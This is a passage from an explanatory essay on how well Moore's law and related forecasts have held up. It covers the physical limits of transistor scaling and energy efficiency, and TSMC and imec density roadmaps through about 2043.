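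### Predictions about Moore's law

Skeptics have a poor record on when Moore's law would end. In 2002 Fixmer was already writing in *Internet Insight* of "perennial predictions" that it would collide with the laws of physics. By 2005 the British columnist Dick Pountain regarded the prediction as a rite of passage for technology journalists, and he had gone through it himself in 1997. *LESS IS MOORE* (Pountain 2012) reprints the column. Forecasters who did not predict an immediate end often gave the law another decade.

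In his 2002 critique *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Ilkka Tuomi argued that the law had never been true. He plotted Intel's processors and found that transistor counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 chip appeared, and every 54 months in the Pentium families. He also rejected the popular claim that counts double every 18 months. At that rate, starting from the 2,250 transistors in Intel's first processor in 1971, the Pentium 4 of 2000 would have had about 1.4 billion more transistors than its actual 42 million.

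Yet transistor counts rose from 2,250 to 42 million in 29 years, doubling about every two years, the rate Moore gave in 1975. Tuomi had shown that progress was uneven and that people misquoted Moore's law. He also predicted that the law would become increasingly misleading, but for transistor counts this was wrong for at least two more decades. Counts rose from 42 million in 2000 to 114 billion in 2022, doubling every 23 months, or every 25 months if we halve the later figure because that product joins two pieces of silicon. These counts don't measure transistor density, which would have to be assessed with separate data.

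Kurzweil responded to Tuomi that price-performance matters more than transistor counts. Tuomi had a fair point about price-performance too. The median price of a desktop computer roughly doubled between 1976 and 1990 and was back near its 1978 level in 1999, so all of the improvement in price-performance came from better machines. Estimates of that improvement therefore depend on how people choose to measure quality, and manufacturers had learned to tune their software to the standard tests.

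Kurzweil's own hardware predictions have also missed their dates. Transistor counts kept doubling past 2019, his latest date for the end of Moore's law. He expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's capacity, which he put at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, by about 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card launched in late 2022 at $1,599, performs about 8 × 10^13 operations per second at ordinary precision, which is nearly 400 times too few per dollar. Even with the card's faster, less precise arithmetic, the shortfall is at least a factor of ten. If price-performance doubled every year, closing a 400-fold gap would take just under nine years. At one doubling every two years, it would take more than 17, which moves his date for a $1,000 brain-scale computer to around 2040.

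Vinge's window for the singularity, 2005 to 2030, has four years left. It is unclear whether hardware levelled off in the early 2000s, which was his warning sign, because processor clock speeds stalled around 2005 while transistor counts kept rising. Good's date has passed, and so has the date of a much older forecast. Fisher and Severini describe how the American historian Henry Adams predicted in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, extrapolating from the rate at which coal extraction was doubling.

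### How far trends usually miss

Famous predictions are a biased sample, because people remember the striking failures and successes. A fairer test applies one rule to many technologies and counts all the errors. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, did this for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with between 10 and 39 years of data on each. They picked a past date, fitted a formula to the data from before it, forecast the unit cost in later years, and compared the forecast with the actual cost.

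Two formulas forecast costs almost equally well. In a generalised Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time. In Wright's law, which an aircraft engineer proposed in 1936 and which was slightly more accurate, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Errors were larger for forecasts further ahead, with the square root of the logarithmic error rising by about 0.025 per year. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. These ranges imply an expected error of a factor of two after 11 years and more than five after 21.

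Farmer and Lafond refined the method. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. They tested it on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from six years of data. The errors grew with the horizon much as the model predicted. Beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, as it would be if some trends were slowing, but few of their series are long enough to test this properly.

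In their data, the price of a transistor fell by about 39% a year, with annual shocks of about 24%. Over 20 years, their formula gives a 22,000-fold fall, with a typical error of a factor of six in either direction. At that rate, a sixfold error amounts to less than four years of progress.

On this evidence, extending an exponential by ten or twenty years is a reasonable way to forecast the cost of a technology, and it has often done better than expert judgment. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades, and *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* had done poorly at predicting breakthroughs. But Kurzweil's 2005 book made forecasts 40 years ahead, twice as far as these tests reach. Farmer and Lafond also left out 13 technologies, including nuclear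 power, that had shown no significant improvement. Neither they nor Nagy and colleagues tested a logistic curve, so their results don't settle the dispute with Modis. However, the most flexible formula that Nagy and colleagues tried fitted past data well and then made large errors on new data, which is a reason to give little weight to how closely Modis's curve fits the past.

Moore's law and Wright's law forecast costs about equally well, so the cause of the trend remains uncertain. Nagy and colleagues found that production nearly always grows exponentially, and when it does, both laws predict the same costs. A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two laws' forecasts usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. If Wright's law describes the real mechanism, costs fall because people keep making and buying more,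 and the exponential decline would end when demand stopped growing, even if engineers were far from any physical limit.

### Forecasts of AI, and forecasters' lifetimes

Recent AI forecasts have both underestimated and overestimated progress. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and forecasters with strong records, reported that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. By contrast, when the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions, it found that progress had been slower than in *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. Both results cover short periods, and progress can be faster than most experts expect without amounting to an intelligence explosion.

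Some skeptics explain optimistic dates by the age of the person giving them. In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would upload their minds to computers, and noticed that the predicted dates fell around each man's seventieth birthday. Kelly later named this pattern the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. According to the law, people predict that favourable developments will arrive just in time to save them.

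The idea is plausible, but it began as an anecdote about a small group. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested it in 2012 on 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The predicted dates were widely scattered, with many falling well before or well after the end of the predictor's expected life. The best-known singularity dates don't fit the seventy-year pattern well either. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045. Vinge, born in 1944, would have been 86 in 2030, the end of his window, but he died in 2024.

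## Physical limits on the transistor

Physics can sometimes reveal a trend's upper limit, which fitting a curve to past data cannot do. Physical limits have already ended one of the trends that made computers faster. For about thirty years, smaller transistors also switched faster and used less energy, so chipmakers could raise clock speeds with each generation. These regular increases stopped in the mid-2000s, although transistor counts kept rising.

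### Dennard scaling

In 1974 the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) derives the result from a short formula:

power per area = (transistors per area) × C × V² × f

Here C is the capacitance of a transistor and its wiring (the charge they store per volt), V is the supply voltage, and f is the clock frequency. Each new generation usually shrinks every length by a factor of about 1.4, so twice as many transistors fit into the same area. Capacitance falls in proportion to length, and the smaller transistors switch faster.

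| Change per generation | Voltage shrinks too | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | × 2 | × 2 |
| Capacitance of each | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Voltage squared | ÷ 2 | no change |
| Clock frequency | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Power per area | no change | × 2 |

The changes in the middle column cancel out. Each generation gave chip designers twice as many transistors, running 40% faster, for the same power and about the same cost.

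The industry never followed the rule exactly. For instance, supply voltages stayed at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006) found in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* that over many generations voltage had fallen only with the square root of transistor length. By the formula, that raises power per area by a factor of 1.4 each generation, so chips were getting hotter well before the rule broke down.

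### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor switches on when the voltage on its gate, the controlling terminal, passes a threshold. Below the threshold, the current falls exponentially as the gate voltage drops, but it never reaches zero because heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross the barrier that holds the rest back. Cutting this leakage tenfold requires lowering the gate voltage by at least (kT/q) × ln 10, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature and q the charge of an electron. At room temperature that is about 60 millivolts, and making a conventional transistor smaller does not reduce it.

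In a transistor with a threshold of 300 millivolts, the current falls by a factor of at most 100,000 as the gate voltage drops from the threshold to zero. Halving the threshold makes the leakage about 316 times larger. Lowering only the supply voltage slows the transistor, because its speed depends on how far the supply exceeds the threshold. According to Dennard and colleagues, lowering both voltages further after the 90-nanometre generation, which had a supply of 1 to 1.2 volts, would have increased total power for a given speed.

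Supply voltages have fallen only slowly since 2005. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the current figure at roughly 0.7 volts (CMOS is the standard technology for digital chips). If voltage had kept falling by a factor of 1.4 every two years from 1.2 volts in 2005, it would have been below 40 millivolts by 2025. The theoretical minimum for switching a transistor is 36 millivolts, at which the on current is only about four times the off current.

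With voltage no longer falling, heat per area would have doubled every generation if clock speeds had kept rising (right-hand column of the table), so chipmakers stopped raising them. *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor* puts clock speeds at about 3 gigahertz by 2005, and *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) dates the end of their growth to 2007. Designers instead used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip, which helps only with work that programmers can divide into parallel parts.

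Better transistors have since greatly reduced leakage. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion transistors of an older, flat design would leak 520 watts, most of the 700-watt power budget of Nvidia's H100 AI chip. The same number of FinFETs, in which the gate wraps around three sides of the channel that carries current, would leak about a hundredth of a watt. FinFETs come closer to the 60-millivolt limit but cannot go below it, so the supply voltage still cannot fall very far.

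### Tunnelling, variation, wires and heat

Electrons can leak through a barrier as well as over it by tunnelling, a quantum effect that grows exponentially as the barrier gets thinner. Tunnelling first became a problem in the insulating layer under the gate, which leaks current once it is less than about seven atoms thick. In 2007 chipmakers switched to hafnium-based insulators, which let the gate control the channel through a thicker layer. The next problem is tunnelling along the channel, from one end of a switched-off transistor to the other. Estimates of the smallest workable gate range from 0.5 nanometres, about one repeating unit of the silicon crystal, to about 3 nanometres. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* argues that shrinking will probably stop at or before 0.7 nanometres.

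Transistors this small also differ from one another. Manufacturers have traditionally set the threshold voltage by adding impurity atoms to the silicon, and these atoms land at random. In a transistor designed to have 10,000 of them, the number typically varies by about 100, or 1%, but in one designed to have 100, it varies by about 10, or 10%. Dennard and colleagues reported in 2006 that leakage already varied tenfold, equivalent to about 100 millivolts of threshold voltage. Designers have to allow for the worst transistors, and a chip without this variation could have used half the energy per operation at the same speed. Leaving the impurities out of the channel removes one source of variation, but rough edges still cause some.

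Wires get worse as they shrink. Making a wire 1.4 times shorter, narrower and thinner multiplies its resistance by 1.4, because its cross-section shrinks faster than its length. Its capacitance falls by the same factor, so signals take just as long to travel along it, while the transistors at either end get faster. In very narrow wires, electrons also scatter off the surfaces and the boundaries between copper crystals, which raises the resistance further. Ho and colleagues list about 600 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules) as the typical energy needed to send one bit across a chip, four times as much as for a calculation on 16-bit numbers.

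All this energy becomes heat. Simulations at imec, a Belgian research centre for chip technology, show power density rising with each new kind of transistor, TechSpot reported. imec also estimates that moving a chip's power wiring to its back to save space and energy could make the chip about 14°C hotter, because heat would spread sideways less easily. Heat also increases leakage, since the 60-millivolt figure is proportional to absolute temperature and reaches 74 millivolts at 100°C. Cooling a chip to the temperature of liquid nitrogen would lower the figure to about 15 millivolts, and Dennard and colleagues considered low-temperature operation for the future. But even a perfect refrigerator needs nearly three joules of work to remove one joule of heat from a chip that cold.

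### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat. Erasure turns two possible states into one, which lowers the bit's entropy by k ln 2, and the surroundings have to gain at least that much entropy. At room temperature the minimum heat is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Current chips operate far above Landauer's limit. Nvidia specifies that a 100-megawatt data centre holds 40,000 of its new Rubin chips and performs up to 1.6 × 10²⁰ floating-point operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 1.4 × 10²¹ on 4-bit numbers. That is about 6 × 10⁻¹³ joules per 16-bit FLOP and 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per 4-bit FLOP. Even the 4-bit figure is 25 million times the limit.

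This comparison is misleading, though, because Landauer's limit applies to one bit and a FLOP involves many. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes 16 logic gates to combine every bit of one with every bit of the other, and 12 adders to sum the results. Ho and colleagues count 368 transistors in such a circuit. A real chip needs many more to fetch the numbers, schedule the work and store the answers. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle, though some of them serve other purposes.

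In *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) calculate that one switch of a state-of-the-art transistor takes 30 to 50 attojoules (1 attojoule = 10⁻¹⁸ joules), and that switching reliably despite thermal noise takes at least 100 kT, or about 0.4 attojoules. These figures allow a rough breakdown of the 25 million. At 40 attojoules per switch, a 4-bit FLOP on Rubin uses as much energy as 1,800 switches. Each switch uses about 97 times the reliable minimum, which is 144 times Landauer's limit, and 1,800 × 97 × 144 is about 25 million.

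Conventional logic cannot recover the factor of 144 without making random errors, although Mamaluy and colleagues note that neural networks tolerate some errors. Reducing the factor of 97 would require a lower voltage, among other things, and leakage limits how far the voltage can fall. Better circuit design can cut the 1,800, but not below the number of switches the arithmetic requires.

### The ceiling for conventional chips

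Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient CMOS chips could ever become. They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

energy per FLOP = Q × N + c × L × N × V²

Q is the energy per switch, N is the number of switches per FLOP (and also the number of wires, assuming one wire per switch), c is the capacitance per unit length of wire, L is the average wire length, and V is the supply voltage. Each quantity was assigned a range of values that an ideal future chip might have.

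| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Switches per 4-bit FLOP | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per centimetre |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

With each quantity at the geometric midpoint of its range, the two terms are almost equal, at about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules each, which gives roughly 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew values at random from the ranges many times. The geometric mean of their results was lower, at 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, because in most draws one term is unusually large and dominates the sum.

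If energy rises with the square of the number of bits, the ceiling for 16-bit arithmetic is 16 times lower than for 4-bit, at 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule. The H100 achieves about 1.4 × 10¹² at that precision, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. One standard deviation on this estimate is a factor of five in either direction, and the ranges behind it are judgments, some spanning two orders of magnitude.

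Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives one rate for estimating how many years this headroom will last. Ho and colleagues cite a slower rate for graphics chips doing 32-bit arithmetic, with efficiency doubling every 2.7 years.

| Headroom over the H100 | Years at 40% a year | Years at one doubling per 2.7 years |
|---|---|---|
| 41-fold (one standard deviation below) | 11 | 15 |
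| 207-fold (central estimate) | 16 | 21 |
| 1,040-fold (one standard deviation above) | 21 | 27 |

Counting from the H100's launch in 2022, the central estimate for reaching the ceiling is between 2038 and 2043. The date is less uncertain than the ceiling because, with improvement of 40% a year, a tenfold error in the ceiling shifts the date by only about seven years.

Recent progress at 16 bits has been slower than either rate. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) gives Rubin's power draw as about 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, which makes it only 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient as the H100 at 16-bit arithmetic. Four years of 40% annual improvement would have given a factor of 3.8. Much of the recent improvement has come from lower precision, which cannot continue for long because numbers are already down to four bits. Rubin's efficiency could still improve 130- to 170-fold at 16 bits and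 240- to 310-fold at 4 bits before reaching the ceiling. Slow progress delays that point, but it also means that chips improve less in the meantime.

The ceiling may also be too high, because it leaves out the energy needed to move data to and from distant memory. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the minimum energy for CMOS at about 100 femtojoules per operation, but it cites Ho and colleagues, whose central estimates are 3.4 femtojoules at 16 bits and 0.2 at 4 bits. Rubin already uses less than 100 femtojoules per operation at 4 bits. A later estimate, Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), adopts the 200-fold figure for current technology. It puts the limit for irreversible computing of any kind at more than a millionfold, but assumes only about ten bit erasures per 8-bit FLOP, far fewer than any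 existing circuit needs.

A 207-fold improvement is fewer than eight doublings, and Solomonoff's four-year series requires infinitely many. If computers could get faster only by becoming more efficient, the series would stop before completing its eighth doubling.

### Technologies outside the ceiling

Stacking transistors gets around the limit on miniaturisation but not the limit on energy. CMOS circuits normally place two complementary types of transistor side by side, while a complementary FET, or CFET, puts one on top of the other. imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* treats it as an option from the A7 node onwards. Chipmakers will need something like this because imec's roadmap keeps the spacing between gates at 42 nanometres from A10 to A5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. Intel has built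 research versions. CFETs save space and perhaps some wiring, but they still have to switch at similar voltages, and stacking the transistors makes heat harder to remove.

New channel materials are at an earlier stage. Some compounds, such as molybdenum disulphide, conduct well enough to serve as a channel in a layer a few atoms thick, and the gate can control a layer this thin even when the channel is very short. In June 2026 imec, the equipment maker ASML and TSMC presented both types of transistor made from such materials on a standard 300-millimetre wafer (Semiconductor Today, *ASML, TSMC and imec present 300mm integration route for industry-ready 2D-material-based transistors*, 2026). The gates were 50 nanometres apart, close to the 48 nanometres of leading silicon chips, and the shortest channels measured 28 nanometres. About 94% of the transistors worked, meaning that their "on" current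 was more than 100,000 times their "off" current. That is a good laboratory result, but at the same rate a chip with 80 billion transistors would have nearly five billion faulty ones. imec describes the result as a test platform. These transistors are still subject to the 60-millivolt limit.

Reversible computing avoids Landauer's limit by not erasing information. Its circuits also recover most of the energy that ordinary chips lose as heat, but they run more slowly because they have to charge and discharge gradually. Ho and colleagues exclude reversible circuits from their estimate and consider them very hard to build in digital CMOS, and no mainstream processor uses them.

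Light is already replacing electrical signals between chips. An Nvidia network switch with built-in optical links is in full production, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years*. Such links make moving data more efficient, but transistors still do the arithmetic. Optical computing, which also uses light for the arithmetic, is much less mature and has no significant share of AI work.

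Mamaluy and colleagues favour analog circuits, which multiply numbers with a few charge transfers instead of thousands of switches. They aim for 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation, but the approach is still a research proposal and depends on redesigned transistors.

### One chip and all chips

These limits apply to the computation a chip can get from each joule, not to total computing. In a summary of their paper, Ho and colleagues multiply their 16-bit ceiling by the world's annual energy consumption, 5 × 10²⁰ joules, and get about 10³⁵ FLOP a year. That is roughly ten billion times the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes 4-bit arithmetic and about 80 times as much energy, and sets its limit at 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year. Its range is 8 × 10³⁴ to 5 × 10⁴¹, so the physical limits leave the total very uncertain. Data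 centres used only about 0.24% of the world's primary energy in 2024, on Sharma's figures, and companies can add computing power by building more chips even if chips never improve.

These limits also do not rule out the machine that Kurzweil's hardware premise requires. A chip at the ceiling could perform his 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second on about 4 watts at 4-bit precision, or 70 watts at 16-bit. A human brain uses about 20 watts. A single Rubin chip already exceeds that rate at 4-bit precision, using around 2 kilowatts. If each of Kurzweil's calculations needs 16 bits, reaching the rate would take five Rubin chips.

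## Measurements of transistor density and the industry's roadmaps

Transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre of chip, is one direct measure of how fast chipmakers are improving chips. It rose by about 32% a year between 1971 and 2020. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, plans to raise it by about 7% a year between late 2025 and 2029.

### Node names, transistor counts and density

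Moore's law is about the number of transistors on a chip, which equals their density multiplied by the chip's area. A manufacturer can therefore raise the count by packing transistors more tightly or by making the chip bigger. Dividing published transistor counts by chip areas gives the density of some well-known processors.

| Processor | Year | Transistors | Area (mm²) | Transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
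| Intel 4004 | 1971 | 2,250 | 12 | 190 |
| Intel 8086 | 1978 | 29,000 | 33 | 880 |
| Intel 80386 | 1985 | 275,000 | 104 | 2,600 |
| Intel Pentium | 1993 | 3.1 million | 294 | 10,500 |
| Intel Pentium 4 | 2000 | 42 million | 217 | 194,000 |
| Intel Core i7 (Ivy Bridge) | 2012 | 1.4 billion | 160 | 8.8 million |
| Apple M1 | 2020 | 16 billion | 119 | 134 million |
| Apple A17 Pro | 2023 | 19 billion | 104 | 183 million |

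From the 4004 to the Pentium 4, transistor counts doubled about every two years. Density doubled only every 2.9 years, and the rest of the increase came from an 18-fold growth in chip area. From 2000 to 2020, density doubled every 2.1 years, almost fast enough to sustain Moore's law without larger chips. Density growth then slowed sharply. The A17 Pro is about 36% denser than the M1, and at that rate density would take nearly seven years to double. Comparing any two chips is imprecise, because designers trade density for speed and on-chip memory is denser than other circuits, but these differences are small compared with the change in the trend.

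Transistor counts can keep rising after growth in density slows. Samavedam's imec presentation *Innovations to Enable Future Logic* shows that counts per chip still followed Moore's law up to 2020. Nvidia's Blackwell AI chip of 2024 has 208 billion transistors, 2.6 times as many as the H100 of 2022. Nvidia achieved most of that increase by joining two large pieces of silicon, each with only 30% more transistors than the H100.

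TSMC (2026) plans to go much further in this direction. A reticle, the largest area that a standard lithography machine can print at once, is about 858 square millimetres. TSMC's largest packages now cover 5.5 reticles, and in 2028 it plans to produce one of 14 reticles, with room for about ten large processor chips and 20 stacks of memory. That is a 2.5-fold increase in two years, faster than Moore's law, and it doesn't require smaller transistors. But the extra silicon makes each package more expensive, whereas under Moore's law chips gained transistors at little added cost.

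Node names make progress look faster than it is. A14 stands for 14 angstroms, or 1.4 nanometres. If that and the "2" in N2 were real lengths, moving from N2 to A14 would shrink everything by 30% in each direction and double the density. TSMC claims a 20% gain in density. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026), a guide to imec's plans from the newsletter Always Be Curious, lists N2's gates as 48 nanometres apart and its finest wires as 22 nanometres apart.

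"Density" also has several meanings. TSMC's headline figure describes an imaginary chip that is 50% logic (the circuits that compute), 30% on-chip memory and 20% analog circuits. These three parts shrink at different rates. If logic alone became twice as dense, the whole chip would become only 33% denser. TSMC also publishes one figure for logic alone and another for the transistors in a designer's layout. *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that a more flexible library of circuit building blocks raised the layout figure for one version of N2 by 11% but left its logic density unchanged.

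### TSMC's nodes through 2029

TSMC's N2 process entered volume production in the last quarter of 2025, according to Hardwareluxx's *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund*, and the company expects A14 to follow in the second half of 2028. A13 is due a year later. Combined with TSMC's own density claims, these dates give the current rate of increase in transistor density.

| Step | Claimed density gain | Years | Gain per year |
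|---|---|---|---|
| N2 to A14, mixed chip | 20% | about 2.75 | 7% |
| N2 to A14, logic only | 23% | about 2.75 | 8% |
| A14 to A13 | 6% | 1 | 6% |
| Moore's law, for comparison | 159% | 2.75 | 41% |

At 7% a year, density takes about ten years to double. Comparing that rate with the 41% of Moore's law is a little unfair, because Moore's law counts transistors per chip and chips used to get larger. But 7% is also less than a quarter of density's own average growth rate of 32%. Skeptics who announced the end of Moore's law were wrong for decades, but they are now largely right about density.

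The steps are small partly because TSMC has changed how it releases nodes. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) reports that the company now offers phone and PC chipmakers a new node every year, and makers of AI chips a bigger step every two years. A13 shrinks A14's layout by about 3% in each direction, so customers can switch with little redesign. N2U, due in 2028, improves logic density by only 2 to 3% over the previous version of N2. The longer step from N2 to A14 is therefore a fairer test than any yearly update, and it gives nearly the same rate.

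The first of the AI nodes, A16, moves the chip's power wiring to the back and is 7 to 10% denser than the N2 version it builds on. TSMC had scheduled it for 2026 but now lists it for 2027. Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, said that A16 would be ready in 2026 and that the new date reflects when customers will want it in volume. His explanation may be true, and a one-year delay to one node is weak evidence of a technical problem.

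TSMC has an incentive to present its nodes favourably, and it chooses the circuits on which it compares them. Customers are unlikely to get more than the advertised density, and many will get less. They are also buying lower power consumption. TSMC says A14 will use 25 to 30% less power than N2 at the same speed, an efficiency gain of 11 to 14% a year. Epoch AI put the efficiency gain for AI hardware at 40% a year, so most of an improvement that large would have to come from chip design and lower-precision arithmetic.

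### Memory

Processors use two main kinds of memory. SRAM sits on the processor and usually stores each bit in a circuit of six transistors. DRAM stores each bit as charge on a capacitor, normally on separate chips, which makes it slower but much cheaper per bit.

SRAM density has grown even more slowly than logic density. Hardwareluxx reports that it rose 6% from TSMC's N5 node to N3E and 11% from N3E to N2. The total is just under 18% in more than five years, or about 3% a year. TSMC plans a 28% gain for A14, to around 48 megabits per square millimetre. If it succeeds, SRAM will shrink faster than logic in that generation, so the stall may not be permanent. DRAM density has been doubling about once a decade, or about 7% a year.

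Slow progress in memory matters especially for AI. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and the processor has to read a large share of them each time the model produces a piece of text. Storing 100 billion weights at four bits each takes 50 gigabytes. Even at A14's planned density, that much SRAM would cover about 8,300 square millimetres, the area of nearly ten of the largest chips a lithography machine can print, with no room left for arithmetic. AI companies therefore keep the weights mostly in stacks of DRAM beside the processor. The processor often has to wait for them, and when it does, adding transistors for arithmetic does little to speed it up. Always Be Curious describes the supply of data, rather than computation, as the bottleneck in modern AI chips.

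imec's proposed remedy is to put memory into the interposer, the slab of silicon that connects the processor to its DRAM. Its roadmap raises the density of this memory from about 40 megabits per square millimetre at N2 to 300 at the A2 node, around 2041. That would be one doubling every five years, faster than SRAM or DRAM has recently managed but less than half the pace of Moore's law.

### EUV and High-NA lithography

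Manufacturers print a chip's patterns by projecting light from a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The finest detail they can print in one exposure is approximately

resolution = k × wavelength / NA

NA is the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on the printing process. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Standard EUV machines have an NA of 0.33 and a resolution of 13 nanometres, which makes k about 0.32. The Dutch company ASML now also sells "High-NA" machines with an NA of 0.55. With the same k, their resolution is about 8 nanometres.

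Resolution here means half the distance from one line to the next, so a standard machine can print wires 26 nanometres apart in one exposure. For wires 22 nanometres apart, a manufacturer needs two exposures with offset masks, a technique called double patterning. A High-NA machine could print them in one exposure but costs about $400 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030*.

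High-NA also has technical drawbacks. *Lithography & Patterning* (2023), a chapter of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), explains that the optics shrink the mask's pattern eightfold in one direction instead of fourfold, which halves the area of each exposure. The largest AI chips no longer fit in one exposure, so their makers must stitch two exposures together or split the design into smaller chips. The image also stays sharp over a shorter depth, which requires a thinner light-sensitive coating. A thinner coating absorbs less light, so random variation in the number of photons absorbed causes more defects. The IRDS expects that within four nodes, manufacturers will need about three times as much light per exposure to control this variation.

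TSMC chose not to use High-NA for any node through 2029. Zhang called the machines "very, very expensive" and said in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reiterates it doesn't need High-NA EUV for 1.4nm-class process technology* that the company would adopt them once they brought a measurable benefit. ASML (2026) announced in September that TSMC now intends to use High-NA in volume production from 2030. The two companies are also developing masks twice as large, which would restore the full exposure area, and hope to have them ready for production by 2033.

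Intel adopted High-NA EUV sooner than TSMC. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel uses it for certain layers of some of its laptop processors, with yields matching those of standard EUV. High-NA was also available to TSMC, which decided that, for now, the extra density was not worth the price. TSMC's small density gains therefore don't prove that it has reached the limit of what anyone can print. IRDS (2020) likewise called the combination of EUV and double patterning "a question of cost, not feasibility".

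### imec's roadmap

imec's roadmap, which it updated in May 2026, sets out the nodes that it expects to follow A14. The main change is the introduction of stacked transistors, or CFETs. Press reports give different dates for them and for the nodes that follow.

| Node | Earlier dates | Later dates |
|---|---|---|
| A7, first with stacked transistors | 2033 | 2034 |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | 2036 or 2037 |
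| A3 | 2038 | 2040 |
| A2 | about 2041 | 2043 |

The earlier dates come from Tom's Hardware, except for the A2 date, which comes from Always Be Curious. Mujtaba's *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034* gives the later dates and says they mark the end of development, not the start of production. Development ends before production starts, so this cannot explain why his dates are later. He took his charts from the Chinese outlet 36Kr, so the two sets probably come from different imec presentations. If the plan holds, it is reasonable to expect stacked transistors in 2033 or 2034 and A3 between 2038 and 2040. When imec wrote about A7 in September, it named no year and described two alternatives to stacked transistors for that node: pushing today's transistors to their limits, or splitting a chip into layers that manufacturers make separately and bond together.

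The roadmap's physical dimensions allow an estimate of density that does not depend on node names. Designers build logic from standard cells, small ready-made circuits whose width depends on the distance between gates. From N2 to A3, that distance falls from 48 to 39 nanometres, and the height of a cell falls from about 132 to 50. The area of a cell therefore shrinks by a factor of

(48 × 132) / (39 × 50) ≈ 3.2

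This is a gain of 9 to 10% a year over the 12 to 14 years from 2026 to A3. Most of it comes from shorter cells, and stacking the transistors allows the last large reduction in height. Under imec's plan, density would double only every seven or eight years, even if every node arrives on time.

The planned dates for new nodes have slipped. Imec's 2022 roadmap, covered in Tom's Hardware's *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036*, put A2 in 2036, according to eeNews Europe's *imec charts path beyond 1nm*. A later version, in PC Gamer's *New chip industry roadmap*, put A2 in 2039, and the 2026 version puts it around 2041. A2 is now about 15 years away, a year further off than it was in 2022. Stacked transistors have also been delayed from 2031, the date 3D InCites' *3D Integration Themes Become a Reality at IEDM 2024* reported in January 2025. A gain of 9 to 10% a year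 is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

### The international roadmap

Engineers from many companies and research institutes compile the industry's international roadmap, which has a mixed record. Its 2015 edition predicted that by 2021 manufacturers would no longer find it worthwhile to shrink transistors and would stack them instead (Physics Today, *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years*, 2016). *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* (Merritt, 2017) reported that the roadmap's successor, the IRDS, had moved the end of traditional scaling to about 2024, with gates by then only 24 nanometres apart.

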